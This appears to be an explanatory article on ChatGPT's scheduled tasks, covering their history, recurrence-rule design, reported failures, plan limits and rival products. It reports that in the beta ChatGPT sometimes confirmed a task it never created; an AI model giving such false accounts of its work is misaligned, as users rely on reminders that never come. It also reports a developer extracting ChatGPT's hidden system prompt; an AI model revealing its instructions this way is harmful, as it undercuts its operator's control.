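# Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT: reminders, recurring work and monitoring from one page

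## What the feature is and how it came about

A scheduled task is an instruction that ChatGPT carries out later, once or repeatedly, without waiting for another message, such as "remind me on Friday to renew my passport" or "send me the weather every morning at seven". ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, has offered scheduled tasks since January 2025, though for most of that time users had to look for them. On 17 June 2026, it added a page for them, called Scheduled, to ChatGPT's sidebar.

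The Scheduled page lists a user's active tasks and when each will next run. The user can pause, resume, edit or delete any of them there. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) describe the other changes made that day. Users could now choose a broad window, such as morning, afternoon or evening, instead of an exact time. They could also set monitoring tasks, which check the web and connected apps (outside services, such as Gmail, that the user has allowed ChatGPT to read or act in) and send a message only when there is something worth reporting. OpenAI also said that all tasks were now "faster and more reliable".

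OpenAI published no figures for that last claim. Neither the June entry nor OpenAI's help article, *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, gives a typical delay, a failure rate or a comparison with the older system. Reliability matters more than speed. Few people care whether a briefing that runs while they sleep takes one minute or three, but a reminder that never comes is worse than no reminder, because the user has stopped keeping track. The closest thing to outside evidence is Android Authority's *I automated my day with ChatGPT Scheduled Tasks*, in which one reviewer used the feature for a week and received a morning briefing and French lesson on time. That is encouraging, but the reviewer's week with only the new system cannot show an improvement on the old one.

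At launch, only paying customers could use the new page. Ten weeks later, on 25 August 2026, OpenAI opened a restricted version to free accounts, so articles from June that describe the feature as paid-only are out of date on that point.

### Why a chatbot needs a clock

A chatbot's language model runs only when someone sends it a message, called a prompt, and stops once it has replied. Suppose someone types at noon, "remind me at four to call the dentist". A plain chatbot can agree, but it can't send the reminder because no message arrives at four to start the model. Even if something did start it, the reply would appear in a chat window that the person isn't looking at.

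TechRadar's *I've been waiting years for ChatGPT's new Tasks feature* (2025) describes how a journalist tried replacing Siri and the to-do app Things 3 with ChatGPT at the end of 2024. The experiment lasted one day, and no reminders came.

Fairly ordinary software around the model handles the scheduling. OpenAI's servers store the instruction with a timetable. At the scheduled time, they pass the stored text to the model much as if the user had just typed it, then send the result as an alert on the user's phone or computer, or as an email. Because this happens on the servers, the app doesn't have to be open on the user's phone. The app does need permission to show alerts, and Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT just got a feature you'll actually use every day*, warned that without it users would probably miss the reminders.

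An alarm clock can handle the simplest scheduled tasks, but a language model can also look something up or write something new at every run. Android Authority's reviewer asked for a twice-weekly reminder to buy groceries that checked the weather forecast each time. On a clear morning, the message was a plain reminder. Later in the week, when the early monsoon showers arrived, it included a warning of high winds.

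The word "reminder" best fits a task that delivers a message at a set time and needs no research. A recurring task runs on a schedule and delivers a result every time, such as a daily news summary. A monitoring task also runs repeatedly, but it notifies the user only when it finds a change.

### The beta of January 2025

OpenAI released the first version, called Tasks, on 14 January 2025 as a beta, an unfinished version that some customers could try. In a post on X, reproduced in BGR's *ChatGPT's New Feature Lets You Make To-Do Lists And Set Reminders* (2025), the company promised one-time reminders and recurring actions. Subscribers to the paid Plus, Team and Pro plans got it first. Everyone else with an account was to get it "eventually", and did so a little over 19 months later. In the meantime, according to Axios' *ChatGPT can remind you to do stuff now* (2025), ChatGPT suggested that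 free users who asked for a reminder try Siri, Google or Alexa.

The beta was awkward to reach because subscribers had to open the model menu and pick a separate entry, "4o with scheduled tasks" (GPT-4o was OpenAI's main model at the time), before typing a request. *ChatGPT Can Now Schedule Tasks in Advance* (Crouse, 2025) reported that users could create tasks on the web, on a phone or in the desktop app, but that the pane for managing them existed only in the web version. Crouse put the limit at ten tasks. Axios put it at 25, which doesn't match other coverage.

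Within a day, Willison (2025), a software developer, got ChatGPT to repeat its hidden instructions for using the scheduling tool and published them in *ChatGPT reveals the system prompt for ChatGPT Tasks*. The instructions list reminders, daily news summaries and scheduled searches as uses for the tool, along with "conditional tasks", in which ChatGPT regularly checks something for the user. For these, the model was to add words such as "and notify me if so" to the stored prompt and choose a sensible frequency, usually weekly.

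That text came from the model rather than from OpenAI, and models sometimes garble what they repeat. But SiliconANGLE's *ChatGPT's autonomous capabilities expand with scheduled tasks and reminders* (2025) described the same ability from the user's side. ChatGPT could look for tickets to a particular band's concerts on a regular schedule and send an alert when it found some. It would not search continuously or buy the tickets.

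Among the first reactions, TechRadar thought Tasks might be ChatGPT's biggest update yet, and BGR saw it closing a gap with Siri and Google Assistant. Crouse was less enthusiastic, arguing that older applications already sent reminders using less energy, and that a model that generates its text can introduce mistakes that a calendar cannot. This is hard to dispute for a plain reminder, since displaying "department meeting" at ten o'clock doesn't require a language model. The case for Tasks therefore had to rest on runs where the model had something to find out or compose. *You can now schedule ChatGPT to perform actions in the future* (Dyos, 2025) mentions one such use, an overview of the day's financial news when the market closes.

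Much of the coverage treated the beta as an early step toward agents. Dyos described an agent as a program that can carry out assignments for a user autonomously, and noted that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said the company would focus on agents in 2025. Unlike a chatbot, which returns an answer, an agent takes a series of steps, often in other programs, to get a job done. By that standard, a scheduled task in January 2025 was a modest agent. It ran unattended, but the user had decided in advance what it would do, and it could do little beyond searching and writing.

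### What was new in June 2026

The Scheduled page came out seventeen months after the beta, and a fair amount of what the June coverage presented as new had existed from the start.

| | Beta, January 2025 | Release of 17 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders and recurring prompts | Yes | Yes |
| How a user starts | Picks "4o with scheduled tasks" from the model menu, then asks | Asks in a chat, or opens the Scheduled page |
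| Where the full list is | A task manager, on the web only | The Scheduled page, on web and mobile |
| Timing | A particular time; the model guesses one if the user gives none | A particular time or a broad window |
| Checks for a change | Repeated searches, with a request to notify "if so" | Web and connected apps, with memory of earlier runs and an end condition |
| Notifications | Push alerts and email | Push alerts and email |

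The page itself was new. Users had previously reached their tasks through the notification settings or through menus in individual chats (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI expands ChatGPT scheduled tasks with new hub*). Broad time windows were also new as a stated option.

Monitoring is harder to date. The conditional tasks in Willison's text are effectively monitoring tasks, so the idea goes back to the first day of the beta. But tasks couldn't check an inbox in January 2025, because OpenAI didn't bring Gmail into ordinary ChatGPT conversations until that August. Tarre also reported that the June version could remember previous runs and stop once it met an end condition, and neither ability appears in the 2025 instructions. The June version was therefore a more capable form of an existing function, though OpenAI may well have made some of the improvements earlier without announcing them.

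According to Sood, a Plus subscriber could now keep five tasks active, down from the ten that Crouse gave for the beta.

On the same day, OpenAI began withdrawing Pulse, which prepared daily updates without users having to request specific ones. It advised Pulse users to schedule a daily briefing instead. Tarre took this as a sign that the company wanted recurring and unprompted work in one place rather than in separate products.

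### How the press received the June release

In Engadget's *ChatGPT now has a hub for scheduled tasks* (2026), the writer admitted to never having thought of asking ChatGPT to do something in the future, and guessed that many readers hadn't either, since OpenAI was making the ability more visible. The writer inferred this from the redesign and had no usage numbers, but it is plausible because the feature's controls had been among the notification settings.

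Other reports support the guess, because they treated scheduling as new that week. Sood wrote of a "new task-scheduling feature" and did not mention the beta. TechRadar had greeted Tasks with enthusiasm in January 2025, but seventeen months later its *I just tried ChatGPT's new 'Scheduled Tasks' feature* (2026) introduced readers to it afresh and called it the closest thing yet to a real AI assistant. The reviewer argued that assistants had always been reactive, so users had to remember to ask. Over about two days, ChatGPT sent a reminder to practise the saxophone, with links to songs worth learning, and an afternoon suggestion for a dinosaur game to play with a small child. The reviewer had a few fewer things to keep in mind but did not claim to have saved much time. Two days is too short to tell whether the benefit lasts.

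The Decoder headlined its article *ChatGPT keeps creeping toward becoming your AI personal assistant*. After a week of use, Android Authority's reviewer thought the feature was excellent for simple needs but no substitute for Zapier, a service that automates work between applications. The complaints were low limits on the number of tasks, a risk that tasks would pause while their owner was on holiday, and long conversations in which the model could lose track of its original instructions. Sood thought the biggest limitation was that people without a subscription could not use scheduled tasks.

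### The releases that followed

On 9 July 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer jobs. It can do research, work across connected apps and files, and produce finished documents, spreadsheets and presentations, and it asks the user to approve important actions. Work included scheduled tasks from the start, so a run could now advance a larger project instead of only producing a message in a chat. Pro, Enterprise and Edu users got Work first, and Plus and Business customers got it over the following days. Free accounts and Go, a cheaper paid plan, did not get it.

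The next changes came on 25 August. Most of the attention went to the opening of the feature to free accounts, which was the headline of Engadget's *Free accounts can now access ChatGPT's upgraded task scheduling tool* (2026). Eligible paying users could also now set tasks in Work to start when something happened in Gmail, Slack or GitHub, which the June version had not allowed.

OpenAI also let users share a task by copying a link to a snapshot of its title, instructions, schedule and time zone. Recipients can read and edit the instructions, and schedule an independent copy that runs in their own account with their own connected apps. The link does not share the owner's chat history, earlier results, saved memories, files or passwords. If the owner edits the original task, the link keeps the old version until the owner copies the link again from the sharing menu.

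Anyone who has the link to a task shared from a personal account can read its full instructions, and the title may appear in a link preview before the link is opened. OpenAI therefore advises users to keep health information, account numbers and similar details out of the title and instructions. Deleting the link stops new people from opening it but doesn't remove copies others have already made. Only members of a company's workspace can open links shared from that workspace.

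On 29 September OpenAI added dots, always-on agents that work toward a user's goals between conversations. Dots did not replace scheduled tasks, which remain available on free and paid plans.

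## The parts of a scheduled task and how it runs

A scheduled task has a title, an instruction and a schedule. The title identifies the task in the user's list. The instruction is the text ChatGPT acts on each time the task runs, and the schedule sets when it runs. Suppose a user types, "every weekday at 7:30 send me five headlines on battery research". The instruction is to find and send the headlines, the schedule is 7:30 from Monday to Friday, and ChatGPT makes up a title.

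A task can be both a reminder and recurring, since its instruction determines whether it is a reminder and its schedule determines whether it recurs. OpenAI's help page shows an example called "Mom's Birthday", a recurring task that contains a reminder and never ends. The battery task is recurring but isn't a reminder, because ChatGPT has to look for something new every morning.

### The life of one task

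The user can type the request in a chat, or open the Scheduled page, select "New task" and enter the instruction and time. In a chat, ChatGPT confirms the task in its reply, but the entry on the Scheduled page is better proof because it shows when the next run is due. For a request typed on a Friday afternoon, the next run should be Monday at 7:30.

For more complicated work, OpenAI's *Set up scheduled tasks* recommends a trial first. The user runs the request once, corrects the result until it looks right, and then asks ChatGPT in the same chat to repeat it. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT prepares briefs for the day's meetings, with links to the relevant emails, and then repeats this every weekday at 9:00. A trial of the battery request would show whether it brings up laboratory findings or carmakers' press releases, so the user could correct it before it runs five times a week.

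At 7:30 on Monday, the model searches the web and posts five headlines in the task's chat, and ChatGPT notifies the user. The Scheduled page keeps the latest result and a history of earlier runs.

Some tasks in the desktop app don't run entirely on OpenAI's servers because they use files, or a "skill" (a saved method for doing a job), that exist only on the user's computer. For those tasks, OpenAI tells users to leave the computer on and the app running.

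A user who no longer wants the headlines can pause the task, which stops the runs and keeps everything else for later. Deleting the task from the Scheduled page removes it but leaves the chat and its old headlines. Deleting the chat pauses the task but leaves it on the list. Archiving the chat can also pause the task, so someone clearing out old conversations can accidentally stop a briefing.

ChatGPT can also pause a task on its own. When the Scheduled page launched, 9to5Mac quoted OpenAI's warning that "unattended tasks may automatically pause after a period of inactivity". OpenAI hasn't said how long that period is or what counts as activity. Unread results may be one trigger. In *Scheduled task paused automaticaly*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a user complained that a daily website check kept pausing with the message "Too many unread executions", even though they opened the notification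 and read the result every day. They suspected that reading a result in the chat didn't count. Another person in the thread objected that scheduling should work like cron, a Unix program that runs commands at set times until someone stops it. But every run uses computing power, which gives OpenAI a reason to pause tasks nobody reads.

Tasks can't open the files in a project (a folder of related chats and documents), even when the user creates the task inside that project. The battery task therefore couldn't compare the morning's headlines with research notes stored there. Scheduled tasks also don't work in voice chats, in GPTs (customised versions of ChatGPT) or in locked chats. To lock a chat, a user must first delete its tasks, including paused ones.

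The user could have chosen a broad window such as "morning" instead of 7:30. OpenAI doesn't say which hours that covers, so someone who wants the headlines before an eight o'clock train would do better to set an exact time, which requires a paid plan.

### How a sentence becomes a timetable

OpenAI has not published a technical description of how ChatGPT turns a request into a schedule. The most detailed account comes from the tool instructions that Willison extracted in January 2025. In that design, the model created a task by calling a tool named "automations" with a title, a prompt and a schedule. The title had to be short, start with a verb and leave out the date and time. The prompt summarized the request as though the user were speaking to ChatGPT, and it also had to leave out the timing. Prompts for simple reminders began with "Tell me to", and prompts for requests that needed research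 began with "Search for".

The schedule had to be in VEVENT, the format for describing events in iCalendar, a standard for exchanging calendar data between programs. *Internet Calendaring and Scheduling Core Object Specification (iCalendar)* (Desruisseaux, 2009) specifies the standard in full. Willison thought the choice made sense because GPT-4o already knew iCalendar and OpenAI would gain little by inventing its own format.

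Under those instructions, the battery request would become something like this:

```
Title:     Send battery research headlines
Prompt:    Search for five recent headlines on battery research
           and send them to me.
Schedule:  BEGIN:VEVENT
           RRULE:FREQ=WEEKLY;BYDAY=MO,TU,WE,TH,FR;BYHOUR=7;BYMINUTE=30;BYSECOND=0
           END:VEVENT
```

The line that starts with RRULE is the recurrence rule. `FREQ=WEEKLY` makes the pattern repeat every week, `BYDAY` picks the days, and the remaining parts set the time to 7:30:00. The model could also have written `FREQ=DAILY` with the same list of days, which would give the same five mornings because the list leaves out the weekend.

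Once ChatGPT has stored the rule, ordinary software can work out every future run without the language model. A mistake in the rule therefore repeats. If the model writes 19 instead of 7 for the hour, the headlines will come at 7:30 in the evening until someone notices. Keeping the timing out of the prompt probably prevents another mistake, because a model that read "every weekday at 7:30" when the task ran might take it as a request to set up a second task.

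For a one-off delay such as "in 15 minutes", the model left the schedule empty and supplied a 15-minute offset. The software added the offset to the current time, so the model didn't need to have the current time itself. If the user didn't give a time, the model had to choose one. In the instructions' example, "every morning" became 9 a.m.

Some schedules are hard to express in this format. A rule combines every listed hour with every listed minute, so the obvious rule for runs at 7:30 and 18:00 also produces runs at 7:00 and 18:30. A rule also can't express a random time. One user in *ChatGPT Tasks ("GPT-4o with Scheduled Tasks") Broken*, a forum thread about the beta, reported repeatedly asking ChatGPT for five reminders at random times between 9:00 and 22:00. ChatGPT either put all five in the first hour or spaced them exactly on the hour.

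### Whether the 2025 design is still in use

Willison's text came from the model, so it needs support from other sources. vra published the same instructions in January 2025, and *gpt4o tasks and automation 03272025* (2025) has matching text from March. *ChatGPT System Prompt* and Dejan's *GPT-5 System Prompt* also contain the wording in instructions extracted from GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025 to succeed GPT-4o as ChatGPT's main model.

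A model inventing text would probably not give several people the same wording over several months. But people who post these prompts can copy from one another, and TechBriefly's *GPT-5 system prompt leak reveals new rules* (2025) reported that readers of the technology forum Hacker News doubted one GPT-5 leak and raised the possibility of decoy prompts. The January 2025 versions are the most convincing, because Willison published his within a day of the release and described how he got it.

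The best evidence for 2026 is a forum post from August, *Scheduled Tasks issue (about timezone, chat windows, rrule setting......)*. The post, by a user of ChatGPT's desktop app on Windows, describes editing the RRULE of an ordinary chat task by hand, so at least part of ChatGPT was evidently still using the format nineteen months after the beta.

A recurrence rule produces exact start times, and the 2025 instructions told the model not to give an end time. That left no obvious place to store a broad window such as "some time in the morning", so OpenAI must either convert it into an exact time or store it some other way. OpenAI hasn't confirmed how this works, and the design has probably changed in some respects.

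### Awkward dates and times

The iCalendar standard specifies exactly how to handle many awkward requests, but ChatGPT may not follow it. The model might write a rule that doesn't match what the user meant, or OpenAI's software might depart from the standard when it applies the rule. *Known RFC Exceptions* lists the places where libical, a software library for handling calendar data, departs from the standard, including its treatment of clock changes.

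A task that runs on the last Friday of each month needs the rule `FREQ=MONTHLY;BYDAY=-1FR` plus a time. The minus sign counts back from the end of the month, according to *3.3.10. Recurrence Rule*, the part of the standard that defines these rules. A model could mistakenly write `4FR`, the fourth Friday, which gives the wrong date in the four or five months a year that have five Fridays.

A request for "the 31st of each month" becomes `FREQ=MONTHLY;BYMONTHDAY=31`. Software that follows the standard ignores dates that don't exist, so this task runs only in the seven months that have 31 days. A reminder to pay the rent at the end of every month needs `BYMONTHDAY=-1`, which means the last day of the month. ChatGPT might work out what the user meant and write the second rule, but asking for "the last day of each month" avoids the problem.

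Clock changes matter most for tasks set in the early hours. When clocks go forward in New York, 2:30 a.m. doesn't exist. The standard originally had two contradictory rules for this. One told software to skip the event, and the other, in *3.3.5. Date-Time*, told it to move the event to 3:30. A correction in the RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2015) settled on 3:30, partly because Google Calendar and other major programs already worked that way. When clocks go back, 1:30 a.m. happens twice, and the standard uses the first.

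The battery task avoids both problems, because 7:30 comes exactly once every day. It could still shift if OpenAI stored its time in UTC, the worldwide reference time, which doesn't change in summer. A New Yorker who set the task in winter would then get the headlines at 8:30 in summer. If OpenAI stores the time with the New York time zone, the headlines keep arriving at 7:30.

The standard allows a time either to stay fixed to a time zone or to follow the user when they travel. CalConnect's *iCalendar Time Zones*, a guide from an industry group for calendar software, illustrates the first with a nine o'clock event in New York, which takes place at eight in Chicago. The second kind, called a "floating" time, has no time zone. On a trip to Chicago, a New Yorker's 7:30 headlines would therefore come at 6:30 local time if the time is fixed and at 7:30 if it floats.

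Willison's examples have no time zone, so they would be floating under the standard. But OpenAI now says a shared task link includes the task's "original time zone", so ChatGPT evidently records one. That makes a fixed time more likely, though OpenAI doesn't say what happens when the user changes time zones. Checking the next run on the Scheduled page before a trip is safer than relying on either rule.

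The battery task has no end date, so under the standard it would repeat forever. CalConnect (2006) accepted that some programs would need to cut such rules short, as long as they kept the original rule when exporting the event. Similarly, when ChatGPT pauses an endless task for inactivity, it keeps the task's instructions.

### Which model runs a task

The beta ran on a variant of GPT-4o, and some accounts still say this of the 2026 version. jtmoulia (2025), in *Scheduling alerts with GPT-4o*, noted at the time that o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, couldn't schedule anything.

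By June 2026, OpenAI said that all ChatGPT models except its Pro models supported tasks. By late November, OpenAI referred only to "eligible" models on the help page and said that availability depended on the task, the user's plan and any workspace settings.

When someone copies a shared task, the copy may keep the model chosen for the original, so at least some tasks must have a particular model attached. OpenAI doesn't say what happens to these tasks when it retires that model. A user who set up the battery task in July can't tell from the help page which model will choose the headlines in December.

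### Late, missed and duplicate runs

Users reported many kinds of failure during the beta. In the forum thread about that version, one person described asking ChatGPT for the top headlines every day at nine. ChatGPT confirmed the request, but no task appeared in the list and no headlines came. Willison's instructions told the model not to claim success if the scheduling tool returned an error. But the model may have written the confirmation without calling the tool at all, which those instructions couldn't prevent.

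Others in the thread never received notifications. One user found that asking ChatGPT to regenerate its reply created a second schedule, so the same task could run twice. The same user saw a task listed for Friday in one place and Saturday in another, and got "missing conversation" errors after deleting chats that contained reminders. A user in Italy received daily summaries of newspaper headlines, but the headlines were the same for several days.

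Tom's Guide's *I let ChatGPT Tasks schedule my day* reports a mistimed reminder and a delayed task. The reviewer asked for a coffee break reminder and got the email at 3 a.m. instead of 3 p.m. A rule with the hour set to 3 instead of 15 would cause this error, though the reviewer didn't see the rule. The reviewer advised giving precise times instead of phrases such as "in 5 minutes".

Reports from 2026 are fewer and mostly concern the desktop app or connected apps. The Windows user who edited an RRULE had set a weekday task for 10:00 in Shanghai, which the website showed correctly but the desktop app showed as about 03:07. The user had created the task at 11:07 local time, or 03:07 UTC, so the app was apparently showing the creation time in UTC. Under iCalendar, a rule without an hour and minute takes them from the event's start time, so the app may have lost part of the rule. The post doesn't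 mention the task running at the wrong hour.

In July, a Plus subscriber's tasks were missing from the Mac app but visible on the web and on an iPhone, according to *macOS app doesn't sync Scheduled Tasks with Web and iPhone (26.715.72359)*. In another thread, *Scheduled task does not call the Gmail plugin*, kholodkid described a task that was meant to sort promotional email at five every morning but never used Gmail, even after the user reconnected it several times. A similar task worked for another forum member.

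In August 2026, one user reported a more serious timing fault in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. According to Mercer's *Codex Scheduled Tasks Running at Wrong Times?*, the task's rules allowed runs at 13:00 and 14:30, but the app showed the next run at about 14:02, and the task later ran at times its rules didn't allow. This account comes secondhand from a company that sells tools for AI agents. Codex has its own scheduling system, and its documentation, OpenAI's *Automations*, describes custom schedules in cron notation, so the fault needn't affect ChatGPT.

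OpenAI's *Users may experience elevated errors in ChatGPT uploading files* (2026) covers about four hours of problems in May 2026 with file uploads and with creating tasks in Codex's cloud version. On 31 August, according to IsDown's *ChatGPT Work seeing elevated errors and latency* (2026), ChatGPT Work had problems for more than five hours, and Plus users lost access to it entirely. Scheduled tasks that run in Work may well have failed during that time. Neither report covers how many runs were lost or whether OpenAI carried them out later.

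These complaints show that runs can fail, but not how often. People whose headlines arrive on time rarely post about it, which makes failures look more common than they are. But someone who forgets about a reminder that never came won't report it either. Calculating a failure rate requires both the number of runs that were due and the number that failed, and only OpenAI has both. The drop in complaints after the beta could mean that the feature improved, as OpenAI says, or that fewer people were writing about it.

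Short reviews can't show how reliable scheduled tasks are. If failures are random, a daily task that fails one time in ten will still run for a week without a miss almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Android Authority's reviewer could therefore have received a week of punctual briefings even with a failure rate that most people would find unacceptable in an alarm clock. If the rate were one in a hundred, a tester would need about 300 runs, or nearly fourteen months of weekday runs, for a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure.

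## Who can use it, within what limits, and what rivals offer

OpenAI limits the number of active scheduled tasks by plan. A task is active if it still has a run to come and the user hasn't paused it. Besides the free version, OpenAI sells ChatGPT to individuals as Go, Plus and Pro, and to organisations as Business, Edu and Enterprise.

| Plan | January 2025 (beta) | June 2026 (Scheduled page) | Late 2026 |
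|---|---|---|---|
| Free | No access | No access | 3 |
| Go | Not yet on sale | 3 | 3 |
| Plus | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Business (formerly Team) | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Edu | No access | 10 | 10 |
| Pro | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Enterprise | No access | 15 | 15 |

In June, OpenAI gave two different lists of eligible plans. It named Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise in its release notes. Its post on X the same day, which Tech Edition's *ChatGPT introduces a dedicated hub for scheduled tasks* reproduces, also included Go. The post was probably right, because the next day Sood reported a limit of three tasks for Go. Sood also reported a limit of ten for Edu, which neither list included.

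### How Plus went from ten tasks to five

Thurrott's *OpenAI Brings Tasks to ChatGPT in Beta* reports, as Crouse does, that the beta allowed ten active tasks. This limit applied to every plan with access. Plus subscribers had a limit of five by 18 June 2026, so their allowance halved at some point in the seventeen months after the beta came out.

The cut most likely came on 17 June, when OpenAI wrote that limits "vary by tier", but it didn't announce the cut and could have made it earlier. Over the same period, the limit rose by five tasks for Pro subscribers and stayed at ten for Business customers.

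In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user asked the company to raise the Plus limit from five tasks to at least ten, the limit Plus subscribers had in the beta. The user wrote that five slots fill up quickly and that Pro is a large price jump for someone who only wants more tasks. Plus costs $20 a month, according to 凤凰网's *9亿人免费用，GPT私人秘书来了* (2026), a Chinese news article about the August opening. The cheapest version of Pro costs $100, so the ten extra tasks cost $80 more a month, or $8 each. OpenAI also sells Pro at $200 and $500, but these versions don't seem to include more tasks, since it publishes a single task limit for Pro.

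### What the limits allow in practice

The plans differ more in how often tasks can run than in how many they allow. According to OpenAI, a recurring task can run at most once a day on the free plan and hourly on eligible paid plans. A free user's three tasks can therefore run three times a day in total, while a Plus subscriber's five can run 120 times (5 × 24), forty times as many. The daily maximum is 240 runs for Business and Edu, and 360 for Pro and Enterprise.

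Hourly schedules and exact times require an "eligible paid plan", and OpenAI doesn't say whether Go is one. Go's limit is therefore either 3 runs a day or 72. If it is 3, Go subscribers get no more scheduling than free users.

These figures are for recurring tasks. A one-time task frees its slot when it finishes, so someone who kept adding new ones could fit in a few more runs. Runs started by an event in a connected app have a separate cap. A plan's ordinary usage limits also apply, as Sood noted, and might stop a heavy user well short of the maximum.

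For many free users, the restriction on timing will matter most. Free tasks run only in broad windows, so a reminder at four o'clock to call the dentist needs a paid plan. A daily news briefing is almost as useful whenever it arrives in the morning. The delay is a bigger problem for monitoring, because a free user watching the price of a flight could hear about a drop almost a day late, or miss a sale that starts and ends between two checks.

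Paused tasks don't count toward the task limit, so someone can pause a weekly football round-up when the season ends instead of deleting it. Users can also combine several jobs into one task. A morning message with the weather, the day's appointments and five headlines takes up one slot instead of three, but all its parts have to share a schedule.

Connecting a bank account to Finances, the part of ChatGPT that tracks spending and investments, may create a task called "Weekly finances update" without the user asking for it. OpenAI began opening Finances to free and Go users in the United States on 2 October 2026. It doesn't say whether the update counts towards the task limit. If it does, it takes up one of a free user's three slots until the user pauses or deletes it. Copies of shared tasks do need an open slot, so a free user with three active tasks can open a friend's link but can't schedule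 the task.

### Why OpenAI would charge for it

OpenAI kept scheduled tasks for paying customers for nineteen months, even though every phone comes with free reminders. It has hinted at only one reason, a gradual release. OpenAI promised from the start that everyone would get tasks eventually, and Thurrott reported that the beta's restrictions would apply for the time being, while the company saw how people used tasks and refined the feature.

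Releasing the feature gradually was sensible because it has to work when nobody is watching, and the faults users reported in the beta suggest that it needed the time. OpenAI also kept its promise with the August opening. But limits normally loosen during a gradual release, and OpenAI halved the task limit for Plus subscribers. A gradual release can explain why free users had to wait, but not why they then got a version with restrictions that OpenAI has not described as temporary.

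Running costs might explain the limits, since a daily task uses computing power every day whether or not anyone reads the results. OpenAI hasn't given cost as its reason, but Microsoft bills by use for Copilot Cowork, an agent that can run prompts on a schedule. Copilot Cowork became generally available to businesses the day before OpenAI released the Scheduled page. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork is now generally available* (2026) tells customers to estimate the bill by multiplying the number of users by how many light, medium and heavy prompts each will send, then applying a cost to each kind. CRN Asia's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork launches worldwide* gives the pay-as-you-go price as one cent per credit. Microsoft was also preparing a cheaper model of its own for everyday jobs.

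Cowork handles long tasks, however, so its pricing is weak evidence about the cost of a reminder or a short briefing. OpenAI's own decisions are better evidence. On 6 August 2026, it announced that free and Go users would get a new default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and unlimited text chats. Less than three weeks later, it gave free users scheduled tasks. If OpenAI can afford unlimited chats, it can probably afford three more prompts a day. Cost may well have been a good reason to exclude free users in January 2025, but it no longer was by August 2026.

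The number of free users is still a good reason for the daily cap. 凤凰网 reports that ChatGPT has 900 million weekly users, of whom fewer than 50 million, or 5 to 6 percent, pay. The article gives no source for these numbers, so they are only a rough guide. If some 850 million free users each had three daily tasks, OpenAI would have to run about 2.6 billion tasks a day. If the tasks were hourly, it would have to run 61 billion. Far fewer people will use their full allowance, but with the cap OpenAI doesn't have to guess how many will.

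Broad windows could also save money by letting OpenAI move runs away from the busiest minutes of the morning, though whether it does this is unknown. Free users can't set an exact time for one-off reminders either, but the saving there would be small, since a reminder takes about as much computing at four o'clock as at any other time that afternoon.

OpenAI's wish to sell subscriptions explains that restriction better. 凤凰网 describes the free version as a trial sample, with just enough tasks for a morning briefing, a price alert and a bedtime reminder, and says anyone who wants exact times or event triggers has to pay. OpenAI hasn't given this reason, but it would take in about $17 million more a month if one in every thousand free users moved to Plus. The free plan carries adverts in some countries, so users who never upgrade may still bring in revenue if a briefing brings them back every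 morning.

The August opening to free users is a poor test of this argument, because the argument fits either decision. Keeping the feature for subscribers gives people a reason to subscribe, but so does a free version that leaves them wanting more. OpenAI hasn't published how many people upgraded after trying the free version, so we can't tell whether it sells subscriptions. The forum request suggests that the same approach doesn't always persuade Plus users to buy Pro. That user found five slots too few, but asked for a higher limit on Plus because Pro cost too much.

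### What Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity offer

The main competitors also offer scheduling, but most limit it to paying users. The table compares what an individual or employee can get in late 2026, with older figures marked.

| Service | What it requires | Most frequent schedule | Active task limit | Where tasks run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 a month | Hourly | 5 | OpenAI's servers, except tasks that need files on the user's computer |
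| Gemini scheduled actions | Google AI Pro or Ultra | Daily | 10 (2025) | Google's servers |
| Gemini Spark | Google AI Pro or Ultra in the US, Ultra elsewhere | Hourly | 50 | Google's servers |
| Claude Cowork | Claude Pro, $20 a month | Hourly | None stated | Anthropic's servers, except tasks that need a folder on the user's computer |
| Copilot Chat | A Copilot licence | Every workday, in Microsoft's examples | None stated | Microsoft's servers |
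| Perplexity Tasks | Perplexity Pro, $204 a year | At least daily | None disclosed at launch (2025) | Perplexity's servers |

Google has two separate products. Scheduled actions repeat a prompt in an ordinary chat with Gemini, its chatbot. 9to5Google reported in 2025 that users could have ten active at once and that each would run within an hour of the chosen time. In April 2026, according to Android Authority, people with personal accounts still needed an AI Pro or Ultra subscription. TechRadar's *Gemini's new Scheduled Actions feature puts catching up with ChatGPT on its dayplanner* gave the 2025 prices as $20 a month for Pro and $250 for Ultra. The Ultra price may be out of date, as Google now offers that plan with two different usage allowances.

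The newer product, Gemini Spark, is an agent that manages whole projects, and its limits are much more generous. Google's *Create & manage schedules for tasks in Gemini Spark* lists a limit of 50 active schedules, which can run hourly or start when a particular kind of email arrives. A schedule stays in the time zone where the user created it until the user asks for a change, whereas OpenAI doesn't explain what happens when a user travels. Spark isn't available in the United Kingdom, Switzerland or the European Economic Area, and it doesn't work with work or school accounts.

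Fifty schedules, each running 24 times a day, would total 1,200 runs a day, but few subscribers could count on nearly that many. Google gives each subscriber an allowance of computing power for all their use of Gemini, and scheduled tasks don't run once it is used up. A task also doesn't run if it comes due while 15 others are running, so someone who scheduled 20 long tasks for 7 a.m. could have five of them skipped.

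Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, offers scheduling through Cowork, its agent for office work. Anthropic's *Schedule recurring tasks in Claude Cowork* lists hourly, daily, weekday and weekly schedules, and the user can choose which model runs each task. Tasks run on Anthropic's servers unless the user has Claude work in a folder on their own computer. Those tasks run only while that computer is awake and the Claude app is open. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork* lists Pro, the cheapest plan that includes all this, at $20 a month or $200 a year. Anthropic warns there that Cowork uses up a plan's limits faster than chat does, so usage limits also restrict people who set many tasks in Cowork. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a separate scheduler. In April 2026 its cloud tasks could run at most once an hour, while tasks on the user's own machine could run every minute.

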